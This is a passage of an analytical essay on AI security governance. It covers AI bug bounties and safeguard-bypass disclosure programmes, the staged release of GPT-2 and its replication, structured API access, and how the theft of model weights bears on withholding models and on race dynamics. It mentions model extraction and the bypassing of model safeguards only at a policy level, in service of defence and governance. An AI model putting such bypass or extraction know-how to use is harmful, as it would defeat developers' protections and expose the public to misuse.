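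The analogy holds much better for the exfiltration of weights. If an outsider discovers that a storage server full of model files accepts connections from anyone, this is clearly a flaw, the owner is usually easy to identify, and the repair may take minutes. Neither report makes this argument, though it's probably the clearest case for borrowing. But fixing the flaw does not recover copies already taken, so it is especially important to find it before a thief does.

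### Early reactions

A week after the Malicious Use report, TechTarget's *AI attacks are coming soon to a network near you* described the report's recommendations as "more a call to action than actual solution". It found some of the advice "anodyne", such as the recommendation that policymakers and researchers work closely together. It found more radical ideas among the open questions, including delayed publication, and mentioned red teaming as another suggestion.

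The complaint is fair for the four general recommendations and most of the questions that follow them, but less so for red teaming, which a company could have started immediately. Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame, who co-wrote the report, described a practical version in SecurityWeek's *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*. For its own models, Endgame limited what the AI could do to the system it ran on, limited the data it took in, and kept probing the model for blind spots before and after release. Anderson had researched sophisticated ways of probing, but he thought doing it by hand was "still a really good idea".

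Other security practitioners in the same article had different objections. Joshua Saxe of Sophos noted that the report left out the use of machine learning to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Thomas Dullien, a mathematician at Google, argued that nobody can tell in advance whether research will prove dual-use. Steve Grobman of McAfee wanted more effort spent on understanding what attackers could do with AI and less on restricting research. Nobody quoted in the article complained that the report had neglected stolen models, so these specialists do not seem to have found the omission obvious at the time.

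Organisations close to the Malicious Use report promoted its advice fairly cautiously. OpenAI's summary of the report described red teaming and the confidential reporting of vulnerabilities as practices "which we should consider implementing in our own research". A year later, on 26 February 2019, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published Avin and Belfield's *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, which recommended both practices to the group drafting the EU's AI ethics guidelines. Avin and Belfield wrote that red teaming "could be a priority", whereas the Malicious Use report had said it "should be a priority" for AI developers. They were slightly firmer than the report on disclosure, suggesting confidential reporting where the report had posed it as a question. They did not mention bounties. The Centre's *Response to the European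 Commission's consultation on AI* mentions "bias or safety 'bug bounties'" in a request that the Commission specify which measures would count as reducing risk.

### What exists in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now run bounties of the kinds that both reports discuss. As *FLARE-AI* recounts, Twitter offered one in 2021 for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm. In 2023 Google and Microsoft set up bounties that cover AI, and OpenAI opened one through the company Bugcrowd for security flaws in ChatGPT and its programming interface. Anthropic followed in 2024 with an invitation-only bounty for model safety. It is hard to say how much the two reports contributed to this. Large technology companies already paid people to report ordinary bugs and might have extended their programmes to AI anyway.

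Bias bounties have become common enough to survey. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) includes only programmes that pay outsiders to find and report bias, and compares them using design choices from the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group. These include how broad to make the scope and whether to publish the findings immediately, after a delay or never. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had left much the same choices to whoever would run the first pilots.

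Google's bounty explicitly covers model theft, and its published criteria (Google, 2023) offer rewards for attacks that extract the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. They exclude attacks that recover these only approximately, and attacks on models that are not confidential. A researcher who trained a close imitation on a model's answers would therefore get nothing under this category, even though imitation is the form of extraction that AI companies now complain about most. Google may exclude approximate copies because an exact copy is easy to check against the original, whereas it is not obvious how similar a model must be to count as stolen.

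In 2025 Google moved its AI bounty into a separate programme, as Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* confirms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists model theft among the qualifying flaws. The maximum rewards differ considerably, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*:

| Flaw | Highest reward before bonuses |
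|---|---|
| Making an AI product take harmful actions ("rogue actions") | $20,000 |
| Getting sensitive data out of it | $15,000 |
| Model theft | $5,000 |

The programme covers flaws in which interaction with an AI system is an essential part of the attack. A break-in at the servers that hold the weights would presumably fall under Google's general security bounties, so the $5,000 figure isn't the price Google puts on its most valuable files. The figure looks very low for a model that may have cost a great deal to train, and a thief could probably hope for more from a rival company. Payments for AI flaws are still a small part of Google's bounties. Expert Insights reports just over $430,000 since Google began to focus on AI systems, compared with nearly $12 million for flaws of all kinds in 2024 alone.

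In 2025 the British government's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute backed a related scheme, setting out principles for what they call safeguard bypass bounty and disclosure programmes. A safeguard bypass is a way to make a model do what its developer has trained or programmed it to refuse. Professional Security reports that they drew on the centre's existing guidance on software vulnerabilities and the institute's experience of judging a public red teaming contest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought such programmes could help keep safeguards effective after release and encourage a culture of responsible disclosure. These programmes protect the public from people who misuse a model through its normal interface, but not from a thief with a copy of the weights, who can run the model without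 the developer's filters.

A 2026 study by Piao and colleagues, summarised in *FLARE-AI*, found that AI vendors' disclosure policies vary substantially in quality, scope and accessibility. The title of *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of vendors' bounty and disclosure policies, describes another difficulty. For example, a researcher who reports that a tool for writing persuasive letters can also write fraudulent ones has not found a bug in the usual sense, and the vendor may not be able to remove the risk without removing the feature.

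Shayne Longpre and colleagues made the fullest proposal for closing such gaps in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written with experts in software security, machine learning and law. They recommended a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI and rules of conduct for the people who look for them. They said developers should run broad disclosure programmes and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. They also called for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected. A traditional bounty connects one finder with one vendor, but a trick that works on one company's model often works on its competitors' models too. The shared infrastructure is an answer to the question from 2018 about whom to notify.

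The promise of legal protection, usually called a safe harbour, addresses an old problem. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues noted criticism that two American laws, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, put security researchers at risk and so made some systems less secure. It is unclear how the second law applies to AI. Musser and colleagues explain that many of its provisions depend on unauthorised access to a computer, and someone who fools a model with a strange input may have been authorised to use it. But another provision forbids damaging a computer without authorisation, and the law defines damage broadly. Musser and colleagues advised against new laws on hacking AI, which could easily cover too much, and pointed out that companies can reduce the legal risk by inviting researchers to test their systems.

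The bounty industry now provides some of the legal protection for researchers. HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) refers to its own safe harbour statement for AI research and urges AI operators to pay outsiders to look for discrimination and safety failures as well as security holes. HackerOne earns its revenue from such programmes, so it is not a neutral judge of their value. A company offering a private safe harbour can also promise only not to sue, and cannot stop a public prosecutor from bringing a case.

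Outsiders know much less about whether red teams now test the security of weights. A company has good reasons not to publish the results of a mock break-in, since they could guide a real one. The public contests and bounties for safeguards test what a model will do for its users, and Google's criteria show only that the company would pay for a successful extraction. When a developer announces that experts have red-teamed its new model, outsiders therefore can't tell how well the weights are protected, if at all, unless the developer also says that the experts tried to steal them.

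## Limits on publication and access

Red teaming, bounties and disclosure deal with flaws in systems that people already use. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues also considered how much of a new system its developer should release. Machine learning researchers put much of their work online, often with the source code, and when they held something back it was usually to keep others from beating them to the next result. Brundage and colleagues asked whether public safety might sometimes also be a reason to withhold a finding, or at least delay it.

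### Three ways to share less

The mildest idea from Brundage and colleagues was a risk assessment before publication. Researchers would consider what might happen if a capability became widely available, then decide whether to publish it and in how much detail. Computer security researchers already did this, often publishing a proof of concept, which shows that an attack is possible, rather than a program that carries it out. Brundage and colleagues weren't sure that AI was ready for this, because few critical systems used AI yet and it was hard to tell which research mattered for security. A scientist who waits may also lose the credit for being first, so they imagined institutions that would hold a paper back until safeguards existed, while protecting its authors' claim to priority.

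Companies were already selling image recognition through central access, without giving customers the model. The provider can limit how fast anyone uses the service, and can forbid harmful uses in its terms, which gives it grounds for legal action. Charging per use can also make large-scale abuse expensive. At a tenth of a cent per message, someone writing ten letters would pay one cent, while a fraudster sending ten million phishing messages would pay $10,000. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that central access keeps the technology from well-intentioned researchers as well as from criminals.

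The last idea was to share some results only among trusted organisations, which would have to meet ethical and security criteria. Companies already exchanged information about cyberattacks in similar closed groups. Members might have to accept random inspections by one another or by an outside agency. A system that finds holes in software could go to such a group first, so that members could find and repair the holes. It would then be published if they concluded that wider release would do no harm. Brundage and colleagues left open whether the arrangement should cover code, papers or even informal notes.

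They stressed the benefits of openness throughout and warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than the risk requires, for example to stay ahead of competitors. They pointed to biologists' debate about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make organisms more dangerous in order to study threats, as a model for discussing restrictions openly.

The warning is sensible but hard to apply, because a company that fears misuse and a company that wants to charge for every query will each keep its model on its own servers. Critics can dispute the public explanations that Brundage and colleagues wanted, but they can't tell from them which motive came first.

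### Ideas, code and weights

Brundage and colleagues drew a simple diagram of their scale of openness, which runs from a vague description to a trained model with tutorials. It shows that the skill needed to reproduce a capability falls as researchers share more. The diagram has no numbers, and they note that there are intermediate levels of openness. A researcher might publish an algorithm but leave out the settings that make it work well, or omit one step in preparing the data.

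The diagram puts source code and trained models at the same point, although someone copying the work gains different things from each. Shevlane and Dafoe separated them two years later. A new scientific insight is most useful to highly capable groups that were nearly able to reach it themselves. Code helps less capable groups, since experts could write it themselves from the paper. Trained models help people who can't afford to train their own.

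If a developer publishes the paper and the code but keeps the weights, an outsider needs little skill to build the model, but still needs data and money for computing. The more expensive the training, the more the restriction depends on protecting the weights from theft.

### From the OpenAI Charter to GPT-2

In April 2018, two months after the Malicious Use report, OpenAI published a charter of its principles. OpenAI was publishing most of its research at the time, but wrote that "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It expected to share more of its work on safety, policy and standards. The Malicious Use report may have had some influence on this position, as three of its authors worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI's summary of the report had listed risk assessments and selective sharing among possible solutions. The Charter covers what to publish,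 but not how OpenAI would protect the research it withheld.

OpenAI first acted on this expectation in public on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model that had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write coherent passages of a page or more, though only about half its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, and released a much smaller version. Over the next nine months it released the rest in stages:

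| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the newly released model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes of the model |
| August | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting text written by GPT-2 |

Parameters are, roughly, the weights, and OpenAI at first gave slightly lower counts for the smaller models.

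OpenAI described the February decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure. The term, borrowed from software security, doesn't quite fit, because the public's tendency to believe what it reads can't be patched like a software flaw. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, OpenAI hoped the delay would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

 

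The same survey recommends that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. OpenAI chose its own partners, signing agreements with four research organisations and giving them either the larger models or a secure interface for generating text with those models. This was a small trial of two ideas from 2018, selective sharing and central access.

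The partners' findings influenced the later releases. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI was more willing to release the largest because it was only slightly more convincing than the previous one. A centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda, and demonstrated this for four ideologies.

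OpenAI also monitored online forums for signs of misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no serious attempts. They conceded that they could see little of what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing. The effect of the delay is therefore hard to judge. Misuse may have been rare because of the delay or because GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing, or it may have been well hidden.

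### Two students rebuild the model

OpenAI knew from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and none had yet published a copy of the largest version. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

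Such restraint is fragile because a single publication can end it. If five groups decide independently and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 33 per cent (0.8⁵).

That same August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2* and made the replica's weights public. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had built it by adapting the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI had not released its training data, so they collected their own from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model performed about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried.

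The students estimated that the computing, which Google provided, cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The original probably cost a similar amount. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. By January 2026 he could train a model for about $73 that scored higher than GPT-2 on a standard set of tests. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

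OpenAI released its own largest model in November to complete the experiment, although other developers had released larger ones by then. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that obscurity could no longer protect GPT-2, because motivated people could replicate it whatever OpenAI did.

### GPT-3 and central access

In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, but kept its weights private. Customers instead used an API, which let their programs send text to the model and receive its continuation. This largely matched the central access that Brundage and colleagues had described. A developer that runs an API can quickly close an abusive customer's account or add a filter, but it can't take back weights it has published.

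Shevlane (2022) developed the idea further in *Structured Access*. He pointed out that software is a tool as well as information, and that people can use it without receiving a copy. Discussions of openness in AI usually focus on how much information to share. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. He thought that both were easier when the software ran in the cloud than when it ran on users' own machines.

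Central access also suits a company with something to sell, so the 2018 warning about commercial motives is relevant here. But openness can serve commercial ends too. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed its board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before Stability AI or another company did. He wrote that the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. The email became public in a lawsuit and is reproduced in Willison (2026). A developer's choice between open and closed release is therefore poor evidence of its motives.

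### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

In the argument over GPT-2, OpenAI borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, and its critics borrowed the view that secrecy protects nobody for long and that defenders need to study an attack to stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether the critics' view applies to AI research. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the wider benefits of open science.

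They argued that a publication's effect on attackers depends on whether attackers can use what they read, and on what they would have learned anyway from their own work, other attackers or other papers. Someone who can't program gains little from a research paper, and a government laboratory may already know what is in it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

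The same two factors apply to defenders, but three more matter for them:

- how many additional people will work on a solution once they know about the problem
- whether an effective solution exists
- how much it costs to get the solution to everyone who needs it

These tests favor publishing software vulnerabilities, because a patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so they learn less from publication.

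In other fields, publishing a discovery can do much less to help defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in every building that used them. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing such findings was normal. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

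Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the weaknesses AI exploits were often harder to fix than software flaws, and closer to flaws in locks, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. They described criminals who had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be removed with an update.

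Automatic detection might help, but it has to be extremely accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 that people wrote, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human-written. OpenAI's best detector for GPT-2 caught about 95 per cent of the model's text, and OpenAI thought a usable system would probably need 99.9 per cent or more. At 99.9 per cent, the website would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones. An attacker can also test text on a public detector and post only what it misses.

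Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They reasoned from examples and did not measure how much misuse any publication had caused or prevented. Their comparison between the fields seems sound to me, but it isn't enough to make a decision about a particular model.

 

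Researchers often defend a publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe asked them to set this aside and choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is reasonable if the field is likely to follow it. But a developer who withholds work and can't influence the others gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents very little, as OpenAI found with GPT-2.

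### The case for openness

Many researchers thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after OpenAI announced the decision, set out a case for release because that side had received little careful thought. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

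Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, argued for openness on security grounds. He thought malicious groups could easily build their own models, so secrecy mostly hindered the people trying to stop them. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI because he did not consider such models dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that researchers needed access to the tools to expose and guard against them. OpenAI's work partly supports this argument. Its detectors became more accurate and robust when it trained them on text from larger models, and outsiders could not generate such text until someone released a larger model.

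Openness also has benefits unrelated to security. Within months of their release, people were using versions of GPT-2 to correct grammar, complete computer code and write poetry. Models that apply what they learn in one language to another can help speakers of languages with few written texts, if those speakers can get the model and adapt it. When laboratories publish their work, outsiders can see what they are building and hold them to account.

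By 2026 the record on GPT-2 supported the critics. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the fear of releasing its weights "a misplaced worry", though he credited that worry with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. He also argued that a few companies should not control superintelligence, and that power should be spread widely.

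Altman's remedy is to give everyone access to AI, which a company can do without releasing the weights. An advocate of open weights could accept his aim but reject the remedy. Customers who rent a model depend on the company's prices and rules, and the company can withdraw the model. Somebody with a copy can keep using it, study how it works and adapt it without asking permission. The falling cost of training strengthens this case, because if many people will be able to build a similar model in a few years, withholding it now concentrates power in return for a temporary gain in safety.

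The disagreement is largely about how dangerous a particular model is and how much defenders could do with the extra time if its release were delayed. GPT-2 is weak evidence on both questions when the model is much more capable. Its release shows that a developer can overestimate a danger, but weights can't be recalled if the developer releases them and the danger turns out to be greater than expected.

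### What withholding depends on

Risk assessments, staged release and central access share the premise that withholding a model works only if other people can neither steal it nor rebuild it. Rebuilding was enough to defeat the restriction on GPT-2, because anyone could download the students' copy six months after the announcement. Even perfect security at OpenAI would have made no difference after that, so poor security could have ended the restriction at most six months early.

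Secure storage of a model's weights matters far more when most people can't afford to rebuild the model than it did for GPT-2. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* puts the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, at more than $100 million. If breaking in and copying a model's weights cost $1 million, stealing GPT-2 would have made no sense, because the thief could have built a replica for a twentieth of that price. Stealing a model like GPT-4 would save the thief at least $99 million. Most groups that want such a model and can't pay to train it have to steal it, extract an imitation or do without.

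Rebuilding a model gets cheaper over time. If the cost of training a model like GPT-4 fell as fast as GPT-2's did, it would drop from $100 million to about $6.4 million after three years and $1 million after five. Costs may fall faster or slower for large models, but secure storage generally protects a model most in its first few years, when withholding it is also most likely to matter.

A leak can defeat a staged release even before anyone has had time to rebuild the model. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) concludes that developers who release a model in stages need to prevent leaks during the process. The leak did limited harm because Stability AI intended to publish the weights anyway, but a developer who never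 meant to publish them would have lost control just as quickly.

That lesson is close to a full statement of the premise, and it came three years after GPT-3. Earlier authors stated parts of it. In the Malicious Use report, Brundage and colleagues asked whether outsiders would be too far behind to develop a centrally held technology themselves. They warned that extraction could undermine central access, and that spies could obtain code that developers withheld. They also imagined the central service running in "secure, interlinked data centers", but did not explain what would make them secure. A reader could assemble the premise from these passages, but they are pages apart, and none of them presents protecting stored weights as a condition for withholding a model.

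In 2019 the discussion focused on whether others could rebuild a withheld model. OpenAI acknowledged in its first announcement that others could reproduce GPT-2, and Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's strategy "relies on these models being difficult to replicate". Both were right about GPT-2, for which theft hardly mattered. Shevlane and Dafoe list three ways attackers might get unpublished knowledge. Stealing it from the developer is not among them, though attackers who share what they know could pass on something stolen. Under Shevlane's later definition of structured access, the developer has to stop users from tampering with the system or reverse engineering it, rather than stop intruders from copying the files.

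Adding theft to Shevlane and Dafoe's framework changes the comparison between publishing and withholding. When a developer publishes a model, attackers get it, but so do the people who build detectors, look for flaws and warn the public. If a withheld model is stolen, most of these defenders don't have it, and if the theft goes unnoticed, they don't know they need to prepare. Withholding a model that is expensive to rebuild and badly guarded could therefore be worse for security than publishing it. A risk assessment before publication would need to estimate the likelihood of theft as well as the effects of releasing the model.

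## Keeping a lead in the early research agendas

Brundage and colleagues asked developers to consider holding back work that criminals could misuse. Dafoe gave another reason for holding work back in his research agenda, which is that a developer far ahead of its competitors can be careful without falling behind. A competitor that steals the leader's model removes much of that advantage, so theft seems an obvious subject for an agenda concerned with races. Dafoe discussed closely related topics several times but never raised theft itself.

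### A short list of threats

Dafoe's chapter on international security opens with one paragraph and a reading list on near-term challenges. The challenges he names are autonomous weapons, cyber-operations and malware that use AI, and political influence campaigns. He refers readers to a syllabus by his colleague Remco Zwetsloot, the Malicious Use report, and three other works on AI and war.

Every case on this list is an attack that uses AI, and none is an attack on a company to steal its AI. Yet theft would have suited Dafoe's purpose well. He thought near-term problems were worth studying because many are "lite" versions of later, larger problems, and solving them could lay the foundation for solving the larger ones. A company that learns to protect a translation model from a competitor will have some of the staff and habits it needs to protect a dangerous model later.

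The Malicious Use report left races out of its scope, and Dafoe relied on that report for near-term threats, so neither document covered theft by a competitor.

### Why a lead might make AI safer

Dafoe defines a technology race by its large gains from relative advantage, so being ahead of rivals matters more than being good in absolute terms. His case for keeping a lead is spread over two sections and goes roughly as follows.

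1. When being ahead brings great wealth or power, developers have strong incentives to sacrifice safety for speed.
2. Making advanced AI safe may require great caution before anyone deploys it, and caution takes time.
3. A developer with a small lead loses it by pausing, while one with a large lead can pause and still be first.
4. Catastrophe is therefore more likely in a close race.
5. When a leader's capabilities spread to competitors, the race gets closer.

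He concludes that leaders should arguably "take steps to prevent their capabilities from diffusing to others".

An invented example shows how much theft could matter. Suppose a laboratory finishes training a powerful system twelve months before its only competitor could. Deploying the system at once would carry a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, and every six months of safety work halves that risk. The laboratory will work on safety until the competitor is about to deploy a similar system. With the full twelve months, it reduces the risk to 10 per cent. If the competitor copies the weights on the day training ends and needs a month to get them running, the laboratory has only that month, and the risk is still about 36 per cent. One view of AI safety that Dafoe describes is that the problem would be manageable with two years to work on the finished system, and almost impossible without them.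 On that view, a theft just after training would be about as damaging as a theft could be.

The thief gets only one model, however. The laboratory still has the people and methods that produced it, and may soon have a better one. How long the thief can keep up with the laboratory depends partly on what the stolen model can do. Dafoe considers the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, and a competitor that stole such a system could use it to build more advanced models.

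Dafoe calls the claim that close races are more dangerous plausible and important, but asks whether it is robust. A footnote cites a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart, which could happen if the leader sees a chance to eliminate the others permanently. An intense race isn't necessarily a dangerous one, since a company can spend heavily without becoming careless, but the model is a good reason to doubt that a bigger lead always brings more caution. If it doesn't, the case against theft by competitors is weaker, though theft still puts a powerful system in more hands.

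### Closing research, state control and coalitions

In 2018 basic AI research was mostly open, and most of what companies kept private applied known techniques. Dafoe thought this could change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as a strategic military or economic asset. He asked how developers might fully or partly close their research or assets, such as computing power.

Keeping research private stops competitors from learning it by reading, which gives them more reason to steal it. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog post that the Future of Life Institute later reposted, Scott Alexander imagines a Dr. Good whose team discovers how to build a superintelligence but puts off building one until the safety work is done. If the team posts its findings online, a Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on his own machine. If Dr. Good keeps them private, Dr. Amoral has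 to rediscover or steal them, and if he tries to steal them, she can delay only for as long as her security holds.

Dafoe also asked when governments would and should get involved, and what legal and other tools they could use to control AI companies. He was especially interested in securitization, which in international relations means treating something as a matter of national security. A government that securitized AI might vet researchers, classify their results or take over the leading projects. Dafoe asked how likely this was before AI became transformative, how it might happen, and how companies and researchers would respond. The slides for his talk *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* also describe a project on what influence the US government and AI companies have over each other.

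The risk of theft is one of the better arguments for involving the state. A company can hire good security staff, but it has no intelligence service to warn it that a foreign government is planning a break-in. But Dafoe thought securitization could undermine the liberal economic order, and a state that guards a model closely may also want to decide what the model is used for.

Leaders in AI could also try to keep their lead by sharing it with allies. Dafoe asked whether leading groups or states could form alliances, and which were likely. If the members share their models, a thief can target the one with the weakest security. If each of five members faces a 5 per cent chance of a successful theft in a given year, and the risks are independent, the coalition has about a 23 per cent chance of losing a shared model that year. But a coalition also turns some potential thieves into partners, so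 its members could still be better off if they were the ones most likely to steal from one another.

The most ambitious arrangement Dafoe considers would give an international agency a monopoly on developing dangerous AI. The precedent is an unsuccessful 1940s plan for an authority that would have controlled dangerous nuclear materials. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing the stock, but an inventory would not reveal the theft of a copied model because the original stays in place.

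Model theft also weakens agreements between competing states. Dafoe expected cooperation to be easier when a party that breaks the agreement needs a long time to gain a dangerous advantage (a long "breakout time"). Training its own model may take a country months or years, during which others could detect the effort and respond, but a country with stolen weights needs only enough computers to run them.

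Poor security can do harm even if nobody steals anything. Dafoe asked how confident a leading team can be about its competitors' performance and its own lead. A team that can't rule out a theft doesn't know whether it still has its twelve-month lead, and may rush for that reason alone.

### Theft and secrets in the text

The words "theft", "steal" and "espionage" do not appear in the agenda's 53 pages. Hacking comes up only in passing: in the title of a book on nuclear weapons, in a remark about AI that is very good at hacking, in stories of programs that found unintended shortcuts, and in a hope that self-driving cars will withstand mass attacks by terrorists. Four other passages come closer to the subject.

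| Subject of the passage | What Dafoe wrote | Why it falls short of model theft |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between companies | Do they patent AI innovations or keep them as trade secrets? | He doesn't ask how well companies keep the secrets |
| Competition between countries | Some in the US and Europe worry that China uses its market power to extract technical competence from Western firms | The worry is about commercial pressure rather than break-ins |
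| Checking compliance with a safety policy | Separating a machine's objectives from its capabilities could allow checks that "leak fewer technical secrets" | The secrets would escape through inspection |
| Properties of safe AI | Systems should behave as intended even under attack | The attacker manipulates the system and doesn't copy it |

The question about trade secrets bears most directly on theft. A company that patents an invention publishes it and can sue anyone who uses it without permission. A trade secret loses most of its value once a competitor has it, and suing a foreign thief may achieve little. If AI companies mostly rely on secrecy, their advantage over competitors depends on their security. Dafoe does not make this connection in the passage, which is about market structure, and moves on to industrial policy.

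His silence is only weak evidence of what he thought. He described the agenda as neither brief nor comprehensive, warned that some of its sentences summarise a large body of thought, and declined to give strong advice on priorities. The word "diffusing" is also broad enough to include theft. But he named many narrower topics, including how voters might coordinate behind a third-party candidate, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the omission.

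### Cheap copies and insecure computers

Early in the agenda, Dafoe explains how AI could spread through the economy very quickly. Training a system can take so much more computing power than running it that the computers used for training could then run thousands of copies.

In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said that training a system took between one million and 100 million times as much computing power as running it. A company that trained the first human-level AI might therefore be able to run ten million copies at once. He said the trained weights make this possible.

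The same ratio helps a thief. Suppose a company trains a model in 30 days on computers that could run ten million copies of it, and a thief has a thousandth of that computing power. The thief would need 30,000 days, or about 82 years, to train the model. With stolen weights, the thief could run 10,000 copies straight away. Groups with the thief's level of computing power far outnumber the leading laboratories.

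Dafoe recommended that researchers try to predict the ratio of training costs to running costs, because it affects how widely people will use a new system and who is likely to innovate. He does not mention that the ratio also largely determines what a stolen copy is worth. His figures were rough estimates for the systems of the time, and the argument weakens as models become more expensive to run.

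He also raises the related problem of "insecure compute". Among the possible causes of a sudden jump in capabilities, he lists abundant, poorly secured computers that "an expansionist entity" could seize. In the chapter on races, he asks how insecure compute, openness and the advantages of moving first affect the competition.

Dafoe puts a security problem at the centre of an argument about races, but he names only the seizure of computing power, not the theft of models. An owner who loses control of a data centre will probably notice because the machines stop doing their job, while an owner whose model has been copied still has the model and may notice nothing. The two dangers also make each other worse. Hijacked computers are no use to an attacker with nothing to run on them, but an attacker who has also stolen a good model can run it on 10,000 hijacked machines.

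### Openness and the spread of technology

Dafoe cited two earlier works for ways to close research. One is *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute. The paper treats openness as several separate choices. A developer can be open or closed about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Trained weights are not on this list, though they could come under capabilities or code.

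Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. He found the later effects harder to judge, partly because they depend on whose interests count. People who care mainly about the present generation have a strong reason to want the benefits of AI soon, and may accept some risk to get them. For people who give future generations equal weight, a delay is a relatively small loss compared with a catastrophe, which would destroy almost everything they value. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was good by both standards. His worry about other kinds of openness was much like Dafoe's, that developers trying to be first may accept more risk to go faster.

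His list is useful for thinking about theft because it shows that a laboratory can be open about some things and closed about others. It could publish its safety methods, announce its goals and describe what its model can do, but keep the weights secret. In *Clopen AI*, the other work Dafoe cited, Krakovna (2016) also asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. She observed that people working on AI safety disagreed about this, and that many were afraid of leaving a few people to create general AI and choose its values. Theft is a poor answer to that fear because, although it breaks a monopoly, it gives the model to whoever was most willing and able to steal it.

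Zwetsloot (2018), in *Syllabus*, gave students of AI and international security a reading list on how long a technological lead lasts. He developed the syllabus from a two-week course at Yale in May 2018 and published it a month before version 1.0 of Dafoe's agenda. He noted that fast diffusion may discourage investment, because competitors soon share the benefit of any innovation, but may also make a race more competitive by keeping anyone from getting far ahead.

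Theft could have the same two effects. A company that expects competitors to steal its next model has less reason to pay for training it, which might slow the whole field, but more reason to hurry if it trains the model anyway. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the main reward comes from selling the model for years or from having it first.

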